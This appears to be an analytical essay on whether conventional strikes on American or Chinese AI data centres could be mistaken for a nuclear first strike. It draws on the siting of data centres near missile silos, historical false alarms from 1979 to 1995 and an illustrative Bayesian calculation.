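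Even officers who correctly concluded that every missile was heading for a data centre would not know whether the warheads were nuclear. Delaney's list of possible Chinese actions includes small nuclear strikes on AI infrastructure and nuclear explosions high above the United States, whose electromagnetic pulse could wreck electronics across much of the country. Delaney notes that a small number of these explosions might be enough to set AI back by years. Seeing only a handful of Chinese missiles would therefore give American officers little reassurance, even though so few could do little damage to the AI industry with conventional warheads.

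### Weapons that look less nuclear

China's other conventional weapons mostly lack the range. The Department of War judges that China's strikes against intervening foreign forces would probably be effective out to 1,500 to 2,000 nautical miles (about 2,800 to 3,700 kilometres) from its mainland, roughly half the distance to Seattle. Chinese bombers and the missiles they carry have a combined reach of up to 5,500 kilometres. To reach farther, the bombers would have to refuel in the air, and the United States could watch them approach for hours.

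Sea-launched cruise missiles could do more. The Defense Intelligence Agency's *Golden Dome for America* (2025) reports that China is beginning to field cruise missiles that threaten Alaska, Hawaii and the West Coast. It appears to put China's current stock of land-attack cruise missiles at 1,000, rising to 5,000 by 2035. China would have enough missiles but would have to bring them within range. Assuming, for illustration, that each submarine carried 20 missiles, a campaign of 320 would require 16 submarines off the American coast at the same time.

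The United States might detect some of those submarines before they fired, which would be alarming because a country preparing a surprise attack on American leaders or bomber bases might also move submarines close to shore. Identifying the missiles in flight would be more reassuring. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists lists no Chinese nuclear cruise missile now in service, so American officers would have good reason to think these were conventional. However, the Defense Intelligence Agency defines the category as missiles that can carry either nuclear or conventional warheads, and an officer might hesitate to rely on a public estimate. The missiles might also reach their targets before the warning system had detected most of them.

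Drones released inside the United States would bypass missile warning. Drones small enough to smuggle in would carry less explosive than the long-range ones that hit Yandex, so China would probably need more than the 320 weapons in the illustrative campaign. It would have to get them all into the country undetected and use them at sites in many states. That seems plausible for a few sites but very difficult for 40, and a second wave would face a country on high alert.

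Security guards and fire crews would see such an attack first, and they might take it for terrorism. The warning centre would have no missile tracks to interpret. Nuclear commanders would still want to know whether there were drones near their bomber bases, but they would have little reason to suspect a disarming first strike if the attacks hit only data centres.

Sabotage and cyberattacks are the easiest options to keep separate from nuclear war, but they are also the hardest to scale up. The Department of War thinks Chinese cyberattacks could cause localised disruption to critical infrastructure, such as a gas pipeline, for days to weeks. Shutting down every large American AI site for two weeks would delay AI by about two weeks, so China would need 13 such shutdowns to reach Delaney's six-month threshold. American operators would presumably fix some of the weaknesses after the first. Physical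 damage would last longer, but saboteurs would face much the same problem of scale as the drone crews.

A cyberattack could also make a later missile launch look more like a disarming first strike. The Department of War expects China to target both military command networks and civilian infrastructure in the opening stages of a war. If the power failed around Omaha, Strategic Command would have to judge whether China was trying to stop a data centre or to disrupt command of American nuclear forces. If missiles followed an hour later, the second explanation would look much more likely.

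Attacking Taiwan's chip factories instead would carry less risk of a nuclear misunderstanding, and much of China's conventional missile force is already based across from the island. But no attack on the chip supply would do much to stop a developer that was months from superintelligence.

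## An American campaign against Chinese data centres

The United States has the long-range conventional weapons that China mostly lacks. It could bomb data centres deep inside China without firing an intercontinental missile, so Chinese officers would probably not have to interpret hundreds of ballistic missile tracks. They would still have difficulty interpreting the attack, because the American weapons best able to reach western China give little or no sign of where they are going, and some of the aircraft involved also carry nuclear bombs.

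### What the United States could send

| Weapon | Nuclear role | Nuclear weapon it resembles | What China might detect before impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomahawk cruise missile, from ships and submarines | None today | The nuclear Tomahawk, now retired, and a planned successor | Little, because it flies low |
| JASSM cruise missile, from aircraft | None | The nuclear cruise missile that B-52s carry | Little of the missile, more of the aircraft |
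| B-52 bomber | Yes | The same aircraft has both roles | Probably the aircraft, hours ahead |
| B-1B bomber | None | Other American bombers | Probably the aircraft, hours ahead |
| B-2 stealth bomber and its successor, the B-21 | Yes | The same aircraft has both roles | Perhaps nothing |
| Dark Eagle boost-glide missile and its naval version | None | At launch, a submarine's nuclear missile | The launch, but not the destination |

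A B-52 can carry 20 JASSMs or 20 nuclear cruise missiles. Sixteen B-52s could therefore launch either all 320 conventional missiles of the illustrative campaign or 320 nuclear ones, and an observer could not tell which by counting aircraft and missiles. Range would distinguish them in some cases, because the longer-range JASSM now in service flies about 900 kilometres and the nuclear missile more than 2,400. Anything released far out over the Pacific and heading for China's interior would have to be nuclear.

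The United States retired the nuclear version of the Tomahawk more than a decade ago, which ought to make the missile less ambiguous, but some Chinese specialists are not reassured. The Jamestown Foundation cites one who wrote in the *Global Times* that nobody can tell a conventional Tomahawk from a nuclear one after launch, and that this may force countries to consider using nuclear weapons preemptively.

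China is least likely to detect the stealth bombers. In June 2025 seven B-2s flew from Missouri to bomb Iranian nuclear sites, and the Pentagon said Iran's air defences appeared not to have seen them. But Israel had been attacking those defences for more than a week, and China's are much stronger. The Department of War thinks China's over-the-horizon radars can probably detect aircraft and ships in the Pacific between Japan and the Philippines on one side and Guam on the other. China also had more than 500 satellites capable of reconnaissance by the end of 2024. It might notice bombers leaving their bases or tankers gathering over the Pacific, and learn that a raid was coming without learning what weapons the bombers carried.

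Dark Eagle, a US Army missile that releases a hypersonic glider, has an announced range of about 2,800 kilometres. From Japan it could reach Inner Mongolia, where China has both data centres and silos, but not the silo fields farther west. Chinese satellites would detect the launch, and officers could infer from the launch point that the missile was probably not nuclear, because the United States has no land-based nuclear missiles in Asia. A launch at sea would be harder to interpret. The Navy is fitting the same missile to destroyers and plans to put it on submarines, but a missile launched from the Pacific could also be a Trident, the nuclear missile carried by American ballistic missile submarines.

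Few of these gliders will be available for some time. The Army has planned three batteries with eight missiles each, and three destroyers would carry 12 each. Those 60 missiles are less than a fifth of the illustrative salvo, so most of it would have to come from bombers and cruise missiles.

### Data centres and silos in the same deserts

China is moving much of its new computing west, where power and land are cheap. The land is empty and far from the sea, which makes it suitable for missile silos too. China Daily's *Riding AI boom, NW China emerges as key computing hub* (2026) reports that renewable power in Xinjiang costs about a third of what industry pays for electricity on the coast. It also cites a Morgan Stanley forecast that remote regions will account for about 70 per cent of new data centre orders.

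The table gives rough distances from each computing hub to the middle of the nearest silo field.

| Computing hub | Nearest silo field | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Hami, Xinjiang | Hami | 100 km |
| Yiwu, Xinjiang | Hami | 200 km |
| Horinger, Inner Mongolia | Ordos | 300 km |
| Zhongwei, Ningxia | Ordos | 400 km |
| Qingyang, Gansu | Ordos | 500 km |

Comparing locations by province can make China's data centres seem closer to its nuclear forces than they are. The data centres at Qingyang and the Yumen silo field are both in Gansu, but they are about 1,100 kilometres apart. Qingyang is closer to China's central warhead store, which Kristensen and colleagues report is in the Qinling mountains, roughly 200 kilometres to the south. An attack on data centres around Beijing, like one on those in Northern Virginia, could look like an attempt to kill the country's leaders.

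Hami is the hardest place to tell a strike on data centres from a strike on silos. The silo field is southwest of the city, and the Yumen field is 380 kilometres southeast of the Hami field, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *China Is Building A Second Nuclear Missile Silo Field*. An aircraft approaching Hami from the southeast could pass close to the Yumen silos. From there, the Hami silos and the city's data centres are almost equally far away and about 15 degrees apart. Even a radar that tracked the aircraft perfectly would not show which it was heading for, since it could turn towards either. A bomber or cruise missile would take about 25 minutes to cover the remaining distance, and a glider travelling at three kilometres a second would take about two minutes.

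A ballistic missile would be easier to interpret. By the earlier calculation, an error of about 17 metres per second in the estimated burnout speed would shift the predicted landing point by 100 kilometres, the distance between the silos and the city. A warning centre that measured the speed more accurately than that could tell whether the missile was heading for the silos or the city.

American officers could rule out an attack on the silos around Cheyenne by counting the incoming missiles. Chinese officers might not be able to do the same at Hami. The Hami field has 110 silos, so an attacker using two weapons per silo would need 220, compared with eight for one AI site. But 14 of the 19 American B-2s could deliver all 220, because each can carry 16 bombs, nuclear or conventional. Since B-2s are hard to detect, an officer who picked up one on radar would not know whether others were coming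 with it.

Leaving Hami out of the campaign would avoid the problem, and for now the United States might lose little by doing so. China Daily describes a 200-square-metre room with hundreds of servers, where the equipment has arrived but skilled staff have not. The plans are much larger. The Decoder, summarising a Bloomberg investigation, reports that plans for 39 data centres in Xinjiang and neighbouring Qinghai called for more than 115,000 advanced Nvidia chips, with about 70 per cent of the capacity in one complex near Yiwu. That complex would have about 80,000 chips, and about as much computing power as Huawei has at Horinger. The project documents do not explain how the owners would get chips that the United States bars from export to China. If the owners do get them, or use Chinese chips instead, sparing the region will leave more computing power intact each year.

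### Attacking air defences first

Hami is about 2,000 kilometres from the nearest coast. Stealth bombers might cross that distance without a fight, but ordinary bombers would need other forces to destroy or jam the radars and missile batteries in their way. Stealth bombers would also be safer with fewer working radars along the route.

Some of those radars may also help protect China's nuclear forces. Kristensen and colleagues note that the Pentagon counts airborne early warning, along with satellites and ground radars, among the systems that suggest China intends to launch its missiles on warning. Shooting down a Chinese radar aircraft to hide a group of American bombers would remove part of the same network.

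The overlap is probably greatest near Hami. The Herald's *Satellite images show China is building launch pads near nuclear missile silos* (2026), a Reuters report, describes two octagonal installations in the desert, about 140 and 230 kilometres southwest of the silo field. Tracks and buried conduits, possibly for fibre-optic cable, connect them to more than 80 concrete pads. Some launch sites there already have air-defence missiles. Other pads could take electronic warfare equipment or, if large enough, mobile intercontinental missiles. Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment told Reuters there was "a real possibility" that the octagons were linked to nuclear command and communications at the Hami field. The analysts Reuters consulted cautioned that nobody outside China knows which weapons will go there.

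Hans Kristensen pointed out that the United States and Russia protect their silos mainly by having many of them, far apart and heavily hardened, rather than with extensive missile defences. An attacker flying to an American data centre near a silo field would not have to fight through defences built for the silos. At Hami, an attacker might have to, and Chinese officers would then lose radars and missile batteries around their silos before any bomb had hit a data centre.

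American planners could leave some shared systems alone. Destroying China's missile-warning radars or infrared satellites would do little to help bombers, and China has so few of these satellites that the loss of even one would be conspicuous.

Fear of retaliation might widen the attack, however. The United States would expect Chinese missiles to hit its bases in Japan and Guam, and its commanders would want to destroy the launchers first. Many of these would be for DF-26s, some of which have nuclear missions. Striking them would mean attacking China's nuclear forces, even if the United States wanted only to protect its airfields.

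### Posen's argument and "misinterpreted warning"

The political scientist Barry Posen described this kind of danger in *Inadvertent Escalation* (1991), which was about a war in Europe. NATO aircraft would have attacked Soviet air defences to reach their conventional targets, which would also have opened routes for nuclear bombers. NATO submarines hunting Soviet ones would have threatened some that carried nuclear missiles. Either operation could have damaged Soviet nuclear forces even if it had no nuclear purpose. Soviet leaders, with poor information and strong reason to assume the worst, might have concluded that they were losing their deterrent. Kroenig and Massa dispute the theory in *Are Dual-Capable Weapon Systems Destabilizing?* (2021). They quote Posen's list of possible responses, which runs from "limited demonstrative or tactical employment" of nuclear weapons to full-scale attacks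 on the opponent's nuclear forces.

Posen's argument hardly applies to an attack on data centres in eastern China with cruise missiles launched at sea, because such an attack could leave the nuclear forces undamaged. It applies much better to a raid on Hami, where aircraft that destroyed the defences around the silos would open a route for nuclear bombers, as Posen feared in Europe. Yet China would still have its mobile launchers and submarines, so its leaders would have less reason to fire at once than if all their nuclear weapons were in the silos. Attacks on DF-26 brigades would bring the campaign closer to Posen's case, particularly if they lasted for days and Chinese commanders could not tell which losses were accidental.

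In *Escalation Through Entanglement*, Acton (2018) added a mechanism he calls misinterpreted warning, which requires less damage than Posen's. One country attacks its opponent's command or warning systems to gain an advantage in a conventional fight. The opponent also uses those systems for its nuclear forces, and wrongly concludes that the attacker is preparing to use nuclear weapons. Because the victim is worried about what is coming next, and not about what it has already lost as in Posen's account, the loss of a single radar could be enough.

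Whether China mistook the loss of a radar during an AI campaign for preparation for a nuclear attack would depend on what it could still observe. If the United States had destroyed the radar to prepare for a nuclear missile attack, launches should follow within minutes. Chinese officers with working satellites could watch for launches, and each minute without one would make that explanation less likely. Watching for launches wouldn't rule out an attack by stealth bombers, which can carry nuclear bombs and which the satellites would miss. It would also fail if American jamming or a cyberattack had cut the link between the satellites and the command centre.

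Acton also warns that a country may mistake cyber espionage for a destructive attack on its warning systems. This risk applies directly to MAIM, whose first steps are spying and cyber sabotage. American hackers looking for a training run might end up in a network that also carried military traffic. If Chinese technicians found them there shortly before the first bombs fell, they could conclude that the United States was disabling their warning systems as part of a disarming first strike.

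A second mechanism in Acton's article could turn the campaign into the attack on its nuclear weapons that China had at first wrongly feared. The United States openly plans for damage limitation attacks on an opponent's nuclear weapons. If China retaliated against American warning sensors, Washington might worry that it would soon lose the chance to carry out such an attack, and launch one. Acton thinks the attack would almost certainly fail, but that political leaders might not fully understand this.

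Kroenig and Massa think all of this is overstated. They say the theory's supporters rarely explain why a leader would deliberately start a nuclear war in such a situation. They consider "use it or lose it" a false dilemma because leaders nearly always have other choices. They also find no case in which a dual-capable weapon led to nuclear escalation, and discuss the Cold War, the 1991 Gulf War and the rivalry between India and Pakistan.

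The first objection is strong here. A Chinese leader who suspected that a disarming strike had begun could disperse more launchers, issue a nuclear threat or wait, and each would be better than inviting certain American retaliation over a mistake. The historical evidence is less persuasive, because none of the three cases includes a large air campaign around a nuclear power's missile silos. Iraq had no nuclear forces in 1991, and the United States and the Soviet Union never bombed each other's territory.

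### Chinese early warning and the promise not to strike first

China is building the means to fire its missiles before incoming ones land, which it calls an early warning counterstrike. The Department of War expects China to refine and practise this for the rest of the decade. The Department thinks China's large radars can probably confirm what its satellites detect, and that its loaded silos are very likely meant to support a rapid launch. Gorgoń (2026), in *Launch on warning*, argues that China's sensors and chain of command reveal more about the change in its doctrine than its growing number of warheads does.

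China's 2025 white paper on arms control mentions improvements in early warning and rapid response, but the Arms Control Association's *Beijing Fills Missile Silos, Claims Continuity* notes that it does not confirm the Pentagon's claim. Jutarnji list's *FOTO Nakon godina nagađanja Kina prvi put priznala što drži u silosima* (2026) reports that in September 2026 China broke five years of official silence about what its desert silos hold. Kristensen and colleagues note that the same equipment would let China disperse its forces and fire quickly in a crisis without a policy of firing on warning alone. Cheng (2025), in *Continuity and Change in China's Nuclear Posture*, judges that China is probably adopting such a policy, but cannot say how much verification its leaders will require before a launch.

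An American campaign with only bombers and cruise missiles might never trigger this system, because it would produce no ballistic missile tracks. Gliders would produce them, and at the speed of the DF-27 test in 2023, one fired from 2,400 kilometres away would arrive in about 14 minutes. The alert would take three or four minutes to reach a command centre, leaving China's leaders about ten minutes. Two dozen launches would be far too few to destroy the silos but enough to threaten the leaders.

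China's safeguards against a hasty decision are hard to judge. The Jamestown Foundation describes a 2018 study of 904 Chinese technical writings on AI, which found that the writers worried more about missing a real attack than about false alarms. The foundation also reports that a Rocket Force research director won praise for removing security measures that slowed command. But in 2021 a writer in the military's newspaper cited past false alarms to argue against automatic retaliation, and in 2024 Xi Jinping agreed with President Joe Biden that people must keep control of nuclear decisions.

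China also promises never to use nuclear weapons first, "at any time and under any circumstances". Firing on warning is compatible with that promise only if the incoming missiles are nuclear. Since no sensor can confirm this before impact, China could break its promise by accident, believing it was retaliating. Waiting for impact before firing would remove this risk, but China might lose the missiles in its silos.

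China told other governments in April 2026 that it would raise its alert level under a nuclear threat and strike back if it "suffers a nuclear attack", according to a statement quoted by Kristensen and colleagues. Read literally, this means waiting for a nuclear explosion before striking back. An early warning counterstrike is meant to be launched before one, and Beijing has not explained how it reconciles the two.

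Analysts describe six stages in China's alert procedure, from everyday readiness to a formal launch order, which only the Central Military Commission, China's highest military body, can give. Months of threats over AI would probably have taken Chinese forces through several stages before the first American bomb fell, with warheads already on some missiles. But a base commander who lost contact with Beijing would still have no authority to fire.

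The promise may not cover every conventional attack either. Cheng finds that China still follows it in doctrine and practice, but that its leaders would probably consider abandoning it if their survival were threatened. The Pentagon thinks they might consider a nuclear response to a conventional attack that endangered China's nuclear forces or the command system behind them. Destroying a few data centres would not endanger either, but destroying a communications site near the Hami silos might.

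### Would China escalate?

Caitlin Talmadge gave the best-known warning in a 2017 article, *Would China Go Nuclear?* She argued that a conventional war with the United States could threaten China's ability to retaliate, and that fear and poor information would make the threat look worse than it was. Chinese leaders might then choose limited nuclear use as their "least bad option", despite China's promise not to use nuclear weapons first.

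Fiona Cunningham and Taylor Fravel reached a more reassuring conclusion in *Dangerous Confidence?* (2019), based on Chinese military writings and interviews with Chinese experts. They found that Chinese strategists doubted anyone could control a nuclear war once it had begun, which gave leaders a strong reason not to start one. The strategists were also confident that a conventional war would stay conventional. Cunningham and Fravel saw a danger in this confidence, because people who don't expect nuclear escalation may do little to prevent it.

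Kroenig and Massa quote an earlier work by Wu Riqiang, a Chinese arms control specialist, in which he expected "high use-it-or-lose-it pressure" on Chinese leaders. In a later article, *Assessing China–U.S. Inadvertent Nuclear Escalation*, Wu concluded that enough Chinese weapons would survive conventional attacks not aimed at them, that Beijing's emergency communications with its forces would probably hold, and that the risk of inadvertent escalation was extremely low.

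According to Cheng's summary, David Logan found that American analysts tend to see the mixing of China's nuclear and conventional forces as deliberate, whereas Chinese analysts often do not. An American planning an attack on DF-26 brigades or shared radars might therefore assume that China had mixed its forces on purpose and had accepted the risk that conventional attacks would hit nuclear weapons. A Chinese commander who had never thought about it that way might assume that the Americans had meant to hit the nuclear weapons.

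Much of the disagreement between Talmadge and Wu is about whether to look at what would survive or at what leaders would believe. A campaign confined to data centres in eastern China should worry neither of them very much, since it could be over quickly and leave China's nuclear forces alone. They would be more likely to disagree about strikes around Hami. Wu's reasoning suggests that China could lose every radar around the silos and still retaliate with mobile missiles, so its leaders would not have to act immediately. On Talmadge's account, the danger depends on whether those leaders would believe during the raid that they could still retaliate.

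Newer evidence complicates the reassuring view. China used to rely mainly on mobile launchers for its survivable force on land, but it has since built hundreds of silos. A missile in a known silo can survive an accurate nuclear attack only if it is launched before the attack arrives. Cunningham and Fravel also based their argument partly on China's lack of nuclear weapons for limited use, but the Department of War now thinks China is probably developing warheads below 10 kilotons, which would suit limited strikes on military targets. Cheng urges caution about the sources, citing Tong Zhao's doubt that experts' writings have much influence on Xi's decisions. However, Zhang finds in Chinese sources that the new forces are meant to meet an old standard, a reliable capacity to retaliate. A government that believed it had met this standard would be under less pressure to fire early.

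Even if China correctly recognised the campaign as an attack on AI, it might also see a threat to its nuclear forces. *China's military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a *New York Times* review of more than 100 Chinese studies, in which military researchers feared that American AI could help to find and strike China's missiles. If the country's leaders share that fear, they would see the bombing of Chinese data centres to preserve an American lead as preparation for a disarming strike in some later year. That would give them a strong reason to retaliate and to build more missiles, but it would not give them a reason to launch their existing missiles before the bombs land.

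## False alarms from 1979 to 1995 and what they show about salvo size

No American, Russian or Chinese officer has ever had to assess a real attack on their country by several hundred ballistic missiles, but American and Russian officers have had to assess false alarms. Four of these are well enough known to show how they did it. American screens showed hundreds of missiles in November 1979 and June 1980. Soviet satellites indicated five in September 1983, and Russian radar appeared to show one in January 1995.

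### November 1979: an all-out attack on the screens

On 9 November 1979 a test scenario got into the live computers of NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command that watches for missile attacks. The screens showed a disarming first strike, which *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* (Wright, 2015) describes as an unmistakable attack on command centres, nuclear bombers and land-based missiles.

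Accounts of the 1979 false alarm differ on how many missiles appeared. *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979), a set of White House and Pentagon memos, mentions more than 200 missiles from submarines. The headline of a later National Security Archive posting gives 1,400 ballistic missiles. The highest figure, 2,200, comes from the memoirs of Robert Gates, a later defence secretary, as quoted in the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). Gates heard the story from Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Jimmy Carter's national security adviser, whose aide William Odom phoned him to report 250 missiles, then called back to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski knew that Carter would have between three and seven minutes to order retaliation, and he was convinced that the United States had to hit back. One minute before Brzezinski meant to call Carter, Odom phoned a third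 time to say that other warning systems had detected no launches.

Data from those other systems showed that the alarm was false. Defense Secretary Harold Brown explained to Carter that the infrared satellites were working normally and that neither they nor the radars had detected anything. Officers at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, received some of this data directly, so they noticed within a minute that something was wrong. By Brown's account, an emergency conference judged the attack false in under six minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes. According to the Archive's headline, NORAD concluded after eight minutes that an "attack was underway", which is hard to reconcile with Brown's memo.

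Even six minutes would have used up most of the time Brzezinski thought Carter had. Meanwhile, ten fighters had taken off, and the president's emergency command aircraft had taken off without him on board. Brown assured Carter that no nuclear forces had gone on higher alert, but Kimball (2019), in *Nuclear False Warnings and the Risk of Catastrophe*, writes that bomber and missile forces went on full alert. Brown wrote within two weeks of the event and could question the people involved, but he also had a reason to be reassuring.

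### June 1980: a faulty chip

At 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, the display at Strategic Air Command showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States. Eighteen seconds later it showed more. Bomber crews ran to their aircraft and started the engines. The display cleared, then showed Soviet intercontinental missiles. Later, the Pentagon's display showed submarine-launched missiles.

*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report for the Senate, traced the fault to a computer chip. NORAD kept its lines open by constantly sending messages in the format of a real warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. The chip randomly replaced some of the zeros with 2s. According to the National Security Archive, the chip cost 46 cents, and the number of missiles shown went from 2 to 200.

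The command posts decided within minutes that the data were false. Their officers said that the sensors had detected no missiles, the numbers followed no logical sequence, and different command posts were getting different numbers. The count was part of the evidence against an attack, because a real salvo grows as more missiles take off and doesn't disappear and then return as a different kind of missile.

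NORAD reproduced the fault on 6 June while looking for its cause, and bomber crews started their engines again. Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had not come close to starting a nuclear war. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), by Congress's auditors at the GAO, said the recent false warnings had "nearly caused an international crisis". Both judgments could be right, since the Soviet Union had already protested about the November alarm.

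False indications were routine. From the start of 1979 to the end of June 1980, American command posts held 147 conferences to evaluate detections that might threaten North America, and another 3,703 about harmless events and changes to the sensors. Hart and Goldwater list only four occasions when officers took the next step and called in more senior people. The officers never took the last step, bringing in the president.

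Two of those four occasions involved real objects. Odom (1979) told Brzezinski in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* that on 3 October 1979 one of three west coast radars had reported with high confidence that a submarine missile would land 150 nautical miles off Oregon. The object was an old rocket body falling out of orbit. In March 1980 the Soviet Union fired four submarine missiles from the Kuril Islands for troop training. The possible landing area of one of them included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon, according to *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (Odom, 1980). The alarm ended after about five minutes, once the officers knew where the missiles would land.

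The March alarm is the least famous of these but the most like an AI strike campaign, because the missiles were real. Checking one sensor against another could not have ruled them out. Only their landing points could show that they were harmless.

### September 1983: five missiles

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Soviet satellites reported that the United States had launched an intercontinental missile, and then four more. Real missiles would have arrived in about half an hour. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the satellite command centre, had only minutes to report to his superiors, and he told them it was a false alarm.

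Commonplace Facts (2015), a history blog, recounts that Petrov had no time to wait for confirmation and reasoned that an American first strike would be massive. He also distrusted the satellite system, which was new. Ground radars never picked up any missiles. The satellites had registered sunlight on high clouds as the heat of rocket motors.

Petrov had more reason to believe the alarm than American officers had in 1979. From 1981, one of the KGB's main objectives was not to miss Western preparations for a nuclear strike, according to documents published by the National Security Archive (2018). Some senior Soviet officials feared that NATO would use its autumn 1983 exercises as cover for such a strike. Three weeks before the alarm, a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner, killing all 269 people on board. Petrov acted on his doubts anyway, but he was an engineer by training, and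 he later suggested that colleagues with a purely military background might have passed the warning on.

### January 1995: one missile

On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a four-stage research rocket from northern Norway to study the northern lights. It looked to Russian radar crews like a missile fired from an American submarine. One missile could not disarm Russia, but a nuclear explosion high above the country might blind its radars, which would be a sensible way to begin a larger attack.

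Russian nuclear forces went on high alert for about eight minutes, and President Boris Yeltsin's aides activated the briefcase from which he could authorise a nuclear launch. The alarm ended when tracking showed that the rocket was flying away from Russia. Norway had announced the rocket launch in advance, but nobody had told the radar crews. Accounts differ on how close Russia came to doing anything irreversible.

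| Alarm | Missiles reported | Time available | Who judged it false | Grounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 1979 | Over 200 from submarines, and perhaps 1,400 or 2,200 in all | Three to seven minutes for the president | Officers at three American command posts | Satellites and radars detected nothing |
| June 1980 | 2, then 200, then changing numbers | Much the same | Officers at four American command posts | Nothing from the sensors, and numbers that made no sense |
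| September 1983 | 5 | Half an hour to impact, minutes to report | Petrov | Too few missiles, and an unproven satellite system |
| January 1995 | 1 | Perhaps 10 to 15 minutes to impact | Russian military command | The rocket was flying away from Russia |

### What the number of missiles can prove

Petrov reasoned that nobody starts a nuclear war with a handful of missiles. The United States had more than a thousand intercontinental missiles in 1983. Firing only five would have left the Soviet arsenal almost intact and given Soviet leaders a strong reason to use it, so a fault in the satellites was a much better explanation for the warning.

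The same reasoning would reassure a government whose data centres came under attack from five or ten conventional missiles. It might not know whether the missiles were nuclear or what they were aimed at, but it would know that nearly all of its own weapons would survive, so it could wait for the explosions. The 1995 alarm shows a limit to this reasoning, because a single missile may be enough to blind a radar or kill a president. A small salvo is good evidence against an attack on missile silos, but much weaker evidence against an attack on the people and equipment needed to order a response.

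This reassurance disappears as the salvo grows. By the earlier rough count, an attacker would need about 1,000 weapons to disarm China and 1,200 to disarm the United States. A few hundred launches could be a large part of such an attack, or all of it if each missile carried several warheads. An officer who saw that many launches and reasoned as Petrov did would have to conclude that they might well be a disarming first strike.

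In 1979 and 1980 American officers dismissed counts in the hundreds because they could show that the missiles did not exist, so these cases don't show that a large count of real missiles would cause little alarm. During an AI strike campaign, satellites would detect the launches, radars would track the missiles, every command post would receive the same numbers, and the count would rise in a logical order. Every check that exposed the false alarms would confirm that this attack was real. Officers would then have to decide what kind of attack it was, which nobody had to do in these four cases.

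### A worked example with invented numbers

Bayes' rule describes how evidence should change a belief. In its simplest form, the rule multiplies the starting odds between two explanations by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the new evidence is under the first explanation than under the second.

Suppose officers at a warning centre know that hundreds of missiles are on their way. Before looking at the details, they put the odds that this is a disarming strike rather than an AI strike campaign at 1 to 4, or a 20 per cent chance. They then count the missiles. The ratios in this table are invented, but they follow the pattern of the earlier estimates, in which most AI campaigns use fewer weapons than a disarming strike would.

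| Missiles counted | Likelihood ratio | Odds of a disarming strike | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1/50 | 1 to 200 | 0.5% |
| 40 | 1/10 | 1 to 40 | 2% |
| 320 | 1 | 1 to 4 | 20% |
| 600 | 3 | 3 to 4 | 43% |
| 1,000 | 6 | 3 to 2 | 60% |

The first two rows express Petrov's inference in numbers. A count of 320 missiles is equally likely under both explanations, so the officers can't use it to choose between them. A higher count is evidence against the AI explanation.

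Say the count is 600, so the odds stand at 3 to 4. A few minutes later the radars predict where the missiles will land. Most of the predicted areas contain data centres and few contain silos, a pattern ten times as likely under an AI strike campaign as under a disarming strike. The odds fall to 3 to 40, or 7 per cent:

(1/4) × 3 × (1/10) = 3/40

The count tripled the odds and the landing areas divided them by ten, so destination is the stronger clue here, but it is also more easily weakened. If many of the data centres were near silos or command posts, the pattern of landing areas might be only twice as likely under an AI strike campaign, and the odds would be 3 to 8, or 27 per cent. If the weapons were gliders whose course nobody could predict, the odds would stay at 3 to 4.

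The order in which the evidence arrives doesn't change the final probability, but it greatly affects what the officers believe while they wait. The satellites provide the missile count first, so for several minutes the officers would think a disarming strike more than twice as likely as they did at the start. Only then might the radar data lower their estimate.

The starting odds depend on political context, and a government can badly misjudge them. The next table gives the probability of a disarming strike for four sets of starting odds, with the same 600 missiles and landing areas.

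| Starting odds | Before any clue | After the count | After the landing areas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 99 | 1% | 3% | 0.3% |
| 1 to 4 | 20% | 43% | 7% |
| 1 to 1 | 50% | 75% | 23% |
| 4 to 1 | 80% | 92% | 55% |

A government that had long believed its rival was planning a disarming strike, as some Soviet officials did in 1983, would still think one more likely than not after seeing most of the missiles heading for data centres. Its estimate would fall to 7 per cent only if the missiles landed in a pattern 160 times as likely under an AI strike campaign as under a disarming strike. Wright thinks American officers in 1979 were sceptical from the start because relations with Moscow were fairly calm. The Soviet Union did not invade Afghanistan until several weeks later.

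Published forecasts can't supply the starting odds. *U.S.-China Nuclear Escalation Risk* (Hu, Kamel and Story, 2026) reports an expert estimate of 1.3 per cent for a nuclear exchange between the two countries by 2030. That estimate covers years in which no missiles are fired, whereas the warning centre needs a probability for the moment when hundreds are already in the air.

The example includes only two explanations, leaving out a nuclear attack on cities or an attempt to kill the leadership. It also treats the clues as independent once the purpose of the attack is known, which would be wrong if, say, large campaigns against AI tended to hit more remote places than small ones.

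### Launch under attack and riding out

Whether a government should wait when the chance of a disarming strike is 7 per cent depends on what it would lose by waiting. Let B be what it would save by launching before impact if a disarming strike were under way, and C the harm it would do by starting a nuclear war by mistake. Launching under attack then makes sense only if the odds of a disarming strike exceed C/B.

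If C is ten times B, a government should launch only when the odds exceed 10 to 1, a probability of 91 per cent. If most of its weapons would survive a strike, B might be a tenth as large, and the probability would have to exceed 99 per cent. But a government that expected to lose its whole arsenal might set B at twice C and launch at any probability above 33 per cent. In the worked example, this government would launch when the count brought the probability to 43 per cent, without learning that the landing areas pointed to data centres.

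An American president may launch under attack but doesn't have to. The National Security Archive (2019) has published declassified documents on how launch under attack entered the American war plan in the late 1970s. Brown argued in 1970 that the possibility of such a launch would make an attack on American silos risky and unattractive for the Soviet Union, and he later approved the option as defence secretary. President Ronald Reagan signed a directive that the United States should not rely on launching early in an "irrevocable manner", but should leave Soviet planners unsure whether it would.

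Several insiders thought even this was a mistake. Odom wrote in 1979 that the warning systems were "just not good enough" to show that American missiles were under attack, and that a quick launch would hit empty Soviet silos. Paul Nitze, a hawkish veteran official, called launching on warning "inexcusably dangerous" in an intense crisis. Robert McNamara, defence secretary in the 1960s, reportedly said he would rather buy 10,000 missiles than depend on it.

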